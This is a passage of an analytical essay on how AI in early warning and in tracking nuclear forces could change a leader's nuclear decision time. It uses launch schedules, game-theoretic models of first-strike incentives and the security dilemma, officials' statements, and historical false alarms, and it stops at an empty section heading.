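# AI and nuclear decision time: how attempts to gain minutes can leave both sides with fewer

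## Decision time and what sets its limit

Nuclear decision time is the interval between a usable warning of attack and the last moment a leader's order to retaliate can take effect. Analysts usually put it at under ten minutes for a US president facing incoming Russian missiles. Military planners are interested in artificial intelligence partly because software that sorts satellite and radar data quickly could leave more of a missile's flight time for deliberation. But similar software can also help find another state's missile launchers and submarines, and a government that expects to lose those weapons has less reason to wait.

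The United States is the best-documented case. Its nuclear command and control system consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a president would learn of an attack and order a response. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports an estimate that it comprises about 250 separate systems. Early warning begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and continues with ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. Analysts at command centres in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The decision then falls to the president, who needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service guide to launch authority.

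### One attack, minute by minute

A missile fired from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine close to the coast might need half that. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public schedule for the 30-minute case. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, spent much of his later career studying nuclear command. The minutes below count from the Russian launch.

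| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plumes and alert the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the attack and the response options |
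| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and computers refine the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president states a choice and proves identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
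| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

Counting back from impact gives the president's deadline. The first warheads arrive at minute 27. The order takes three minutes, the crews take two, and emptying the silos takes five, so the president must decide by minute 17. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves seven minutes for the decision.

Other sources give slightly different figures. A 1975 RAND Corporation report, one of the declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from a president's decision to missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes. That would move the deadline to minute 20 and give the president three more minutes. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, cites expert estimates of less than ten minutes between the president's notification and the point at which the ability to respond is at risk. Higgins (2025), in *AI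 Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives a figure of potentially less than 20 minutes, but counts from the detection of the launch and so includes the time officers spend assessing the signal and reaching the president. The estimates roughly agree when counted from the same starting point.

The president may also have to decide in those seven minutes with incomplete evidence and without some advisers. US procedure calls for two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, in practice satellites and radar, before analysts treat an attack as real. The radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already weighing a response. A president who decided at minute 11 might be relying on satellites alone, in a system that has produced false warnings before. Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in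 exercises and in real events, and that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president's options come from a book of prepared plans. Knight-Boyle reports that Strategic Command can improvise a small strike fairly quickly but could not design a new strike with hundreds of weapons in the time available.

An attack from a nearby submarine would leave too little time for this schedule. If the first warheads land at minute 15 and the order still takes ten minutes to carry out, the president would have to choose by minute 5, before the briefing has begun. The fastest published figures, from Knight-Boyle, allow one minute for the Pentagon to send the order and two for the silo crews to act on it. That moves the deadline to minute 12, about two minutes after the briefing ends, but ignores the time the missiles need to fly clear. Officers would presumably shorten the procedure,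 and in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring the president in at once. In Blair's judgement, cruise missiles from submarines off the coast might give no warning at all.

### Who has to meet the deadline

All of this arithmetic assumes that the United States wants to launch its silo-based missiles before the Russian warheads land. Firing back after detecting an attack but before it arrives is called launch on warning. Some writers call this "launch under attack", while others use that phrase only for a launch after the first explosions. The alternative to launch on warning is to ride out the attack, waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate.

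The last row of the table shows why waiting is possible. US submarines would begin to fire some eight minutes or more after the first Russian warheads exploded, but the delay need not matter because the attack would not have hit them. Although their crews need longer than silo crews to prepare a launch, around 12 to 15 minutes from receipt of the order by most estimates, minute 27 is not a deadline for a hidden submarine. A state that trusts such forces does not have to decide before impact. Its decision time is limited instead by how long its surviving weapons, commanders and radio links can keep working, which may be hours or days.

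The fullest official study of this point is *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), which Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. It traces most of the time pressure to missile silos. The United States can detect an attack on the silos and launch the missiles before it arrives, but it cannot move them out of the way. Bombers can take off, given enough warning, without committing anyone to a strike, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. If an attacker aimed at only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain and the president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure would become severe only under a massive attack that looked likely to succeed.

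The possible loss of command is a second source of pressure, independent of how many missiles survive. A president who believed that the command system was fragile, or who did not expect to live through the attack, might order a strike while it was still possible. Submarines are of little use to a government that cannot reach them. The United States therefore keeps airborne command posts and aircraft that trail long antennas to signal submerged submarines, and the law sets a line of presidential succession.

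A president may still have reasons to hurry after riding out an attack. Chambers and colleagues describe a regional war in which an opponent has used a few nuclear weapons. The president might want to respond before a second strike, or before the military position or allied support collapsed. Those pressures build over hours or days without setting a fixed deadline. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, similarly contrasts the minutes available in a launch-on-warning case with the days or weeks possibly available in others.

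Accounts differ on whether the United States is a launch-on-warning state. Higgins says it is. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have kept the option but adopted a policy of not relying on it. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, finds it unclear from public sources whether US plans centre on launching early or on waiting, and describes the ambiguity as deliberate. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a government can keep an option ready without relying on it. However, a Russian planner can observe missiles that are able to launch within minutes of an order but has no way to check what a president would do with them.

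Analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of launching silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping it, because an attacker who cannot count on catching the silos full has less to gain from attacking. Critics answer that a president who could not launch in haste would necessarily have time to wait for better information. The dispute depends on how much extra deterrence the silos provide when the submarines would survive anyway. Here the study's own evidence supports the critics. Chambers and colleagues find that Russia could not destroy most US nuclear forces unless it became dramatically better at tracking submarines. If that is right, the United States could lose its silos and still retaliate, though such an improvement in tracking would weaken the critics' case.

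Not everyone shares this confidence in what would survive, and the more serious disagreement is about command. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes the command system, the silos and the bomber fleet in its peacetime posture as acutely vulnerable, but does not list submarines.

### Four terms

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. The clearest example is a missile submarine on patrol, which could still fire even if an enemy destroyed every silo and airfield in the country.

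*Counterforce* attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that command them, rather than its cities or industry. An example would be an American strike on North Korean missile vehicles in their garrison, before they could scatter and hide.

*First-strike stability* exists when neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. It depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose an attacker must use two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If the missile inside carries three warheads, the attack destroys one more warhead than it uses. If the missile carries only one, the attack destroys one fewer than it uses, so the attacker has less reason to strike first. The United States has reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each, which makes them less attractive targets.

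A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe and provoke a response. US planners have long wanted enough weapons to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before launch, to limit the damage to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) objects that this gives Russia or China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, before the American weapons arrive. The association campaigns for smaller arsenals, but this argument does not depend on that position. The association says Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official in charge of a current strategy review, also wants to give this goal less weight.

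### How the nine nuclear-armed states differ

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2025. They differ widely in how quickly they could fire and who may give the order. The public knows a good deal about these arrangements in the United States and Britain but little about those in Israel and North Korea.

| State | Launch on warning | Who may give the order |
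|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps the option; stated policy is not to rely on it | The president alone |
| Russia | Keeps the option; its 2024 nuclear policy names reliable data on incoming ballistic missiles as grounds for nuclear use | The president |
| China | Pledges no first use; moving towards the ability for its silos | The top leadership, through the Central Military Commission |
| France | No; relies chiefly on submarines at sea | The president |
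| United Kingdom | No; keeps a submarine on patrol | The prime minister |
| India | No known posture of this kind; pledges no first use | A political council under the prime minister |
| Pakistan | No known posture of this kind | The National Command Authority, under the prime minister |
| Israel | Unknown; does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Not public |
| North Korea | No known satellite warning system; a 2022 law calls for an immediate strike if an attack endangers its command | Kim Jong Un |

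The American position looks unlikely to change soon. Colby told senators in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned no formal review of nuclear posture, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He also praised the first Trump administration's declaratory policy. A less formal strategy review followed. China's position is changing. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 reaffirmed the no-first-use pledge, but outside analysts think China's newer warning and command systems could support launch on warning, according to IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*.

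Decision time depends on geography as well as posture. India and Pakistan share a border, and SIPRI notes that shorter flight times between neighbours leave less time to decide and add to the pressure to respond. A warning system built for 30-minute flights would be of little use to either country. Their decision time depends far more on whether their weapons and leaders would survive a first strike.

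Britain has gone furthest in removing time pressure from the decision. In peacetime, each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and all contact is lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

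## How two states seeking more time can both end up with less

Britain's sealed letters make a hurried decision unnecessary. Other nuclear-armed states want to speed up the work that precedes the decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command systems so they can process more information faster. The Pentagon calls this aim "decision advantage".

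Whether a state gains time depends on how its rival responds. A simple model with two states, A and B, shows how both could end up with less. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of countries.

### Minutes gained and minutes lost

Under launch on warning, a leader has whatever time remains after officers have assessed the attack and before crews must start carrying out an order:

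decision time = warning time − detection and assessment − transmission and launch

Suppose B's missiles give A 30 minutes' warning. A's officers need 8 minutes to detect the missiles and judge what they are, and A's forces need 7 minutes to receive an order and launch. That leaves A's leader 15 minutes to decide. Blair's figure of seven minutes for a US president comes from the same calculation with tighter numbers.

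| Situation (minutes) | Warning | Detection and assessment | Transmission and launch | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| A uses AI to halve assessment | 30 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| B then deploys closer or faster missiles | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| The same missiles, but A has no AI | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

A gains four minutes from the software and then loses 15 to B's new missiles. Even with those missiles in place, A has more time with the software than without it, as the last row shows. The software therefore reduced A's time only if B deployed the missiles because of it.

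B could have such a reason, because if A can launch its silo-based missiles sooner, B would need missiles that arrive sooner to destroy them before launch. However, states also move missiles forward for reasons unrelated to a rival's software, and in that case AI is a pure gain for A. But A can save at most the eight minutes it spends on assessment, while B can remove much more than that by moving its missiles.

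### Losing the option to wait

A state that does not now need to launch on warning could lose much more decision time. Suppose A and B have 200 warheads each. Each thinks it needs 20 surviving warheads to deter an attack and expects a quarter of its force, or 50, to survive, so neither leader has to decide before impact. Suppose also that the surviving commanders and radio links would give each leader six hours.

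Each state then learns that the other is using AI to track mobile launchers and submarines. Each fears that only 2.5 per cent of its warheads, or five, would now survive. Since five is fewer than 20, both adopt launch on warning. Both have also bought the faster assessment software, which saves four minutes of processing, so each leader has 19 minutes to decide instead of 15. That is still five hours and 41 minutes less than each had before.

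The expected survival rate can fall from 25 to 10 per cent without affecting either leader's deadline, because the 20 surviving warheads would still be enough. A slightly lower rate brings the deadline forward by hours. Years of gradual progress in tracking might therefore have no visible effect on a rival's posture and then change it abruptly. Missile defences would make that change come sooner. If B could shoot down half of the warheads A fired back, A would need 40 survivors, and the 50 it originally expected would leave little margin.

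Large arsenals offer some protection. With 1,000 warheads, a survival rate of 2.5 per cent leaves 25, which is still enough. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* similarly concludes that large and varied arsenals will probably remain relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state has a margin for delay and error if its forces are secure enough that a surprise attack cannot destroy it. It can see what its rival does before responding, and it need not act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. A vulnerable state has to choose before it knows what its rival has chosen.

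Launch on warning is one possible response to vulnerability. The introduction to the essay collection *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also lists pre-delegation and a greater emphasis on pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to attack.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

Suppose A's leader must choose between striking now and waiting. Let V_peace be the value A places on avoiding war, V_first the value of a nuclear war that A starts, and V_second the value of one that B starts. Let p be the probability, in the leader's judgement, that B is about to attack. Waiting is then worth

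p × V_second + (1 − p) × V_peace

Striking is worth V_first whatever B intended. It looks better than waiting when

p > (V_peace − V_first) / (V_peace − V_second)

If peace is worth 0 to A, a war that A starts (V_first) is worth −60 and a war that B starts (V_second) is worth −100, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. A's leader would therefore have to think an attack by B more likely than not before striking first. If better tracking allowed A to destroy more of B's weapons on the ground, V_first might improve to −30, and the threshold would fall to 0.3. Better tracking by B also lowers A's threshold, because it makes waiting more dangerous for A. If V_second worsened to −120 while V_first stayed at −30, the threshold would be 0.25.

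The threshold is higher if B's forces are secure. If B could retaliate almost as heavily after A's strike, V_first might be −95, and A's leader would need to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking. If starting the war were as bad for A as being struck first, striking would not be justified however sure the leader was of an attack. When that is true for both states, they have first-strike stability.

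A threshold of 0.3 would still be far above any leader's peacetime estimate of the probability of an imminent nuclear attack, so the inequality matters mainly in a severe crisis. The fall from 0.6 to 0.3 also assumes that the leader considers some nuclear wars much worse than others. A leader who thought losing three cities was nearly as bad as losing thirty would set V_first close to V_second, and better tracking would barely change the threshold.

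Launch on warning is a middle course between striking now and waiting. If it reduced the harm from an attack by B from −100 to −80, with V_first at −60, A's threshold for striking first would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. Launch on warning can therefore reduce the pressure to pre-empt. But A also accepts a risk of launching on a false alarm, which B has to take into account.

Non-nuclear weapons also affect these values. In a policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Benjamin Zala argues that analysts should judge the risks of AI alongside the growing importance of "strategic non-nuclear weapons", which include precision conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. These could improve V_first, because an attacker that destroyed nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons might expect its victim to hesitate before launching a nuclear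 response.

Zala distinguishes between the risk of removing humans from the decision to use such weapons and the risk of using AI to inform human decisions, particularly in early warning. Faulty advice changes p in the inequality, so a system that overstated the threat could push a leader past the threshold even if neither side's forces changed. Zala also sees a stabilising use for AI that spots anomalies, which could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive.

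### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So far we have treated p as a given number, but in practice it depends partly on how frightened the other side is. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may only want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

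Schelling tried to show that two calculating players would grow more afraid of attack with each round of reasoning about the other's fear, but his simplest model did not produce that result. Each player in the model receives 1 if nobody attacks, h for a successful surprise attack, −h for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has a known probability, P, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Neither has reason to attack as long as both players' values of P are below 1 − h.

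When h is 0.5, a 0.2 risk of attack on each side does not change either player's choice. If one player's risk rises to 0.8, both attack. The player still at 0.2 strikes in self-defence, and the other, expecting this, strikes too. The risks of attack either stay at their starting values or rise to 1.

Schelling's more general rule is to wait as long as P/(1 − P) is less than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. It gives the same thresholds as the inequality above. When V_first is −60, the losses are 60 and 40, so the threshold probability is 0.6. When V_first is −30, they are 30 and 70, so the threshold is 0.3.

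A spiral is avoided only if both players know the risks, and governments in a crisis would not know them. Suppose B cannot tell how alarmed A's leader is, and thinks A's estimate of p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. While A's threshold is 0.6, B has no reason to fear a calculated strike, because A's estimate cannot be that high. If tracking lowers A's threshold to 0.3, two-fifths of the range lies above it, so B faces a 40 per cent chance that A will strike. If B's threshold has also fallen to 0.3, that chance exceeds it and B has reason to strike first, although neither government wants a war.

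Schelling found two other ways for the fear to build. One is nervousness, which makes people more likely to shoot without deciding to. The other is an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. For a given budget, officers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before responding. Its rival then has more reason to fear a mistaken launch, and may demand less evidence too.

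The result depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each state starts with a 1 per cent risk of mistaken launch during a crisis and adds half of the risk it sees in the other. Both risks settle at 2 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, both settle at 10 per cent. If each adds all of it, both keep rising.

Better equipment may not prevent this. Schelling noted that some improvements in warning could be "perverse", because a new system might produce fewer false alarms at any given level of sensitivity, but two states that each chose a setting for their own protection could still end up with more of them. Schelling put more weight on secure retaliatory forces, which reduce the need to react quickly to what may be an error. By the same reasoning, Schelling argued that a state that cannot eliminate its own risk of irrational attack may benefit from visibly limiting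 its ability to achieve surprise, because its rival then has less reason to pre-empt.

### Restraint and pursuit

In the model, both states would keep their hours of decision time if neither developed the means to track the other's forces. Whether they can hold back depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. In the table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's score comes first. "Pursue" means developing AI to find and target the other side's nuclear forces.

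| | B restrains | B pursues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | Prisoner's dilemma: 3, 3. Stag hunt: 4, 4 | Prisoner's dilemma: 1, 4. Stag hunt: 1, 3 |
| **A pursues** | Prisoner's dilemma: 4, 1. Stag hunt: 3, 1 | Both games: 2, 2 |

The game is a *prisoner's dilemma* if each state would most like to be the only one with the capability. Each then does better by pursuing it whatever the other does, so both score 2 when they could have scored 3. The game is a *stag hunt* if each state prefers mutual restraint to being the only one with the capability, but each still needs to trust the other to hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. If the scores are taken to measure how much each outcome is worth to a state, restraint is the better choice when the state thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold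 back too.

The games differ in the value of being ahead. A one-sided tracking capability could limit damage in a war and perhaps give its owner leverage in a crisis, but it would also leave its owner facing a frightened rival with missiles ready to launch. If leaders think the benefits outweigh that danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma; if not, they are in a stag hunt. The American interest in destroying enemy weapons before launch suggests a prisoner's dilemma, while critics of that goal are in effect arguing that the game is a stag hunt.

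Even in a stag hunt, fear of falling behind can prevent cooperation, and Jervis considered this fear the strongest force behind the security dilemma. Suppose a state that showed restraint alone would almost certainly be destroyed in a war, and its leaders scored that outcome at −4 instead of 1. They would then need to be about 86 per cent confident that the other side would also show restraint before choosing it themselves. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a rival's current good intentions offer limited reassurance.

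Repetition can help, because two states that expect to face the same choice repeatedly may each forgo an advantage now to preserve the other's restraint later. But each has to be able to see whether the other has held back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same programmes and disagree about who was ahead.

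Governments may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concluded that building was advantageous. It left out the case where neither did. An official who compares only "we have better AI" with "they have better AI" also leaves out mutual restraint.

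### One network for warning and targeting

Jervis thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if states could protect themselves with equipment that was useless for attack, and if others could recognise it as such. In 1978 he classed early warning as purely defensive, along with fortifications and hardened missile silos, because it did not make a first strike easier. On that view, one state could buy better warning without giving another any reason to worry.

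AI weakens this distinction when one network serves both purposes. The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of sensors in space that supply both real-time intelligence and warning of missile attack. A network that combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals might help A recognise preparations for an attack, but it might also help A locate B's launchers. Not every sensor is useful for both tasks. An infrared satellite that detects a rocket plume, for example, is of little use for finding a parked vehicle. The overlap is greatest in the software that combines many kinds of data, and B cannot inspect that software from outside.

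Anti-submarine forces posed a similar problem before AI. The United States wanted to protect its shipping from Soviet attack submarines, but the forces needed for this could also threaten Soviet missile submarines. Jervis thought it would be difficult, though not impossible, to design forces that could do one without the other. He also saw that a state might need anti-submarine research to learn whether its own submarines were safe. Similarly, a government that wants to know whether a rival could use AI to find its launchers has to build good tracking software and test it on its own launchers, and the rival may take this for preparation to attack.

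Jervis combined this question with that of whether attack or defence has the advantage. For nuclear weapons, a secure ability to retaliate has much the same effect as a strong defence, because it makes attack pointless. States are safest when retaliation is secure and each side can tell protective equipment from threatening equipment. Two states with hidden submarines and separate warning systems come close to this. Shared sensor networks would make their intentions harder to read, but both could still feel fairly secure while the submarines stayed hidden. If tracking also made retaliation doubtful, they would be in the case Jervis called "doubly dangerous", in which states that want only to keep what they have behave like aggressors.

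### Why belief is enough

A leader's decision depends on how many warheads the leader expects to survive an attack, not on how many actually would. It likewise depends on the leader's estimates of p and both war values, not on their true values. If 50 of each side's warheads would survive, but A and B each expect to have only five left, they will adopt launch on warning just as they would if the tracking worked.

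A government need not even think that the tracking probably works. Suppose A's planners give it a 20 per cent chance of success, with five survivors if it succeeds and 50 if it fails. The average is 41 survivors, about twice the 20 they need. But if they require a 90 per cent chance of having at least 20, they fall short, because the chance is only 80 per cent.

Jervis observed that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, and they may feel more or less vulnerable than they are. A real weakness puts no time pressure on leaders who don't recognise it. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how exposed their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

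SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a perceived technological imbalance can intensify security dilemmas, and that fear of falling behind may push a state to integrate more AI. Rendall and colleagues, writing about AI far more capable than today's, cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent tracker. They still think unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

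China's nuclear build-up is some evidence that perceived vulnerability can shape policy. SIPRI thinks the build-up probably reflects, among other things, China's concern that advanced US conventional weapons could undermine its deterrent. But SIPRI also expects key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term. The evidence is only suggestive, because the build-up has several causes and is a different response from launch on warning.

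### What the result depends on

Both states end up with less time only if several assumptions hold together.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| B shortens the warning time in response to A's faster assessment | A keeps the minutes it gained |
| Both states have secure forces at the start | A state already relying on launch on warning has only minutes to lose |
| Both come to doubt that enough weapons would survive | Only the state with doubts loses its hours; the other keeps its own but faces a more hurried rival |
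| Neither can restore its confidence quickly by hiding, moving or adding weapons | The threat leads to an arms build-up or better concealment, with no earlier deadline |
| Both have sensors good enough for launch on warning | A state without them may turn to pre-delegation or pre-emption |
| Leaders think that striking first would greatly reduce the damage they suffer | The first-strike threshold stays high, though the earlier deadline remains |
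| Neither can verify what the other's AI is for | States in a stag hunt can agree to hold back |

The assumption about doubt matters most. Without it, the survivors stay above 20, neither leader has to decide before impact, and AI can change at most a few minutes of processing. In the model, AI's actual ability to track launchers and submarines matters mainly because it affects that doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise argues that the more a country trusts its own retaliatory forces, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain.

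## Using AI in early warning to gain minutes

In the two-state model, software could save state A at most the time its officers had spent on assessment. Real warning systems have the same limit. On Blair's schedule, nine minutes pass between the first satellite detection of a Russian attack and the end of the president's briefing, and AI could speed up only part of that work.

### The warning chain

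A satellite can detect a missile only after its motor ignites, and sometimes only after it has climbed above the clouds. AI cannot make that detection happen earlier, but it could shorten the time needed to tell a missile from other sources of heat. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the infrared sensors on the Defense Support Program satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The US Space Force retired the last two of these 1970s-era satellites in September 2026, leaving the work to newer ones.

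Ground radars for missile warning cannot see past the horizon, so a missile from Russia has to climb into view before they can confirm what the satellites reported. Faster computing cannot shorten that wait. Once a radar is tracking the missile, better software might need fewer measurements to predict where the warhead will land. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing US systems as semi-automated, with computers helping to detect and track possible launches and human operators interpreting the results.

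A computer system then combines the sensors' data. US Space Command runs that system, the sensors and the Missile Warning Center, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written answers he gave senators before taking charge of Strategic Command, Correll says that sensors from outside the traditional warning network could make alerts more accurate.

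The Pentagon wants AI for this step but has not yet bought it. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar tracks and classified intelligence reports. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Each alert would carry a confidence score. The request covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear warning in particular.

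Officers then need to know what the object is. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a heat signature with those of known missiles and spot odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. Both uses could remove false tracks before officers spend time on them. But a missile test and the first shot of a war can look much alike in the opening minutes, and Agahi notes that AI may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

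Blair's schedule gives the warning teams three minutes to report how confident they are. Software could assemble the evidence in seconds, but officers would still need time to understand and question the result. US policy also keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. There is little public evidence that machine learning is now used at this stage. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, and gives cybersecurity for command systems as an example of where work continues.

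Finally, officers have to reach the president and explain the situation. AI could prepare a clearer summary or a shorter list of options, but it could do much less to shorten the five minutes that Blair allows for getting the president and advisers on the line. The table applies illustrative time savings to his schedule.

| Stage (minutes) | Blair's schedule | With AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
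| Launch to satellite detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment by warning teams | 3 | 1 |
| Reaching the president and advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Briefing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Left for the decision | 7 | 9.5 |

Two and a half minutes would be a gain of more than a third, but all of it would come before the radar evidence arrives. The time could still be useful for finding a missing adviser or asking how the system had been behaving that day. Even if assessment and briefing took no time, the gain would be four minutes.

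### What officials have said about time

US commanders describe decision time as a goal of modernisation. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that work on the command system would "expand Presidential decision space". Strategic Command divides that system into three functions, Detect, Decide and Direct. Decide is supposed to give the president and advisers enough time to consider their options. Cotton also said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". These aims are compatible if AI speeds up the work that comes before the decision, but the president may gain no time if it speeds up the decision itself.

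Air Force general Ty Neuman told a 2025 conference that speed was "probably the most critical thing" AI could offer, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He wanted AI to find the fastest secure route for a message from the president to the forces, which would save time after the decision and let the president decide later. The article also quotes Cotton, who said in November 2024 that he hoped to offer a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would help most in a limited war, where planners have to design a new strike. It would save little time in a seven-minute decision that already relies on prepared plans.

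GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Correll told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst does, which would give analysts more time to warn leaders. Such warning comes before any launch and might gain hours or days rather than minutes. It could also shorten the slowest stage in the table, because a president who already expected trouble would have advisers standing by. But Correll said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service, partly because intelligence data is still confined to separate agencies and commands.

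In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials argued for using AI in early warning. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said that faster detection might give a president more time, and that even a few minutes "matter a lot". Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, thought it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of the whole command system, because the important limit was on the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Vaddi, Congress has encouraged the use of machine learning to combine sensor and intelligence data, provided that this adds no new risk to strategic forces.

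Other governments have said much less about time. Britain and France adopted versions of the American human-control pledge in 2022, and China joined the United States in a shorter statement in November 2024. These statements are all about who makes the decision and don't address how long that person has. None of the American officials said how many minutes AI would save in early warning.

### Four false alarms

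The best-known false alarms show what slowed officers down, and what reassured them.

| Date | What failed | How long it took | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, United States | Data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system | About six minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 1980, United States | A faulty computer chip put random numbers of missiles on command-post screens | Minutes to rule out an attack; days to find the chip | The screens disagreed and the sensors showed no launches |
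| September 1983, Soviet Union | A satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five US missiles | Minutes for the duty officer; longer for radar to confirm | The officer's judgement, then the absence of radar tracks |
| January 1995, Russia | Radar crews had not received notice of a Norwegian research rocket | Several minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

In 1983 the duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and that he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. Neither consideration came from the sensors. Accounts of the 1995 case differ on how seriously Russian commanders took the alarm, but President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

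AI would probably have helped most in 1980, because anomaly-detection software could have flagged that no sensor had detected the missiles shown on the screens. In 1979 it might have made matters worse. The false data depicted a realistic attack, and a classifier trained on simulated attacks could have labelled it as real with high confidence. In 1983 a classifier would have needed earlier examples of the same kind of reflection, and the satellite system was too new to have recorded many. The 1995 rocket was real, and better software might have projected its path sooner, but the main problem was that Norway's advance notice had not reached the crews.

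Vaddi argues that the United States has since made such errors much harder, though not impossible.

### How far to believe an alarm

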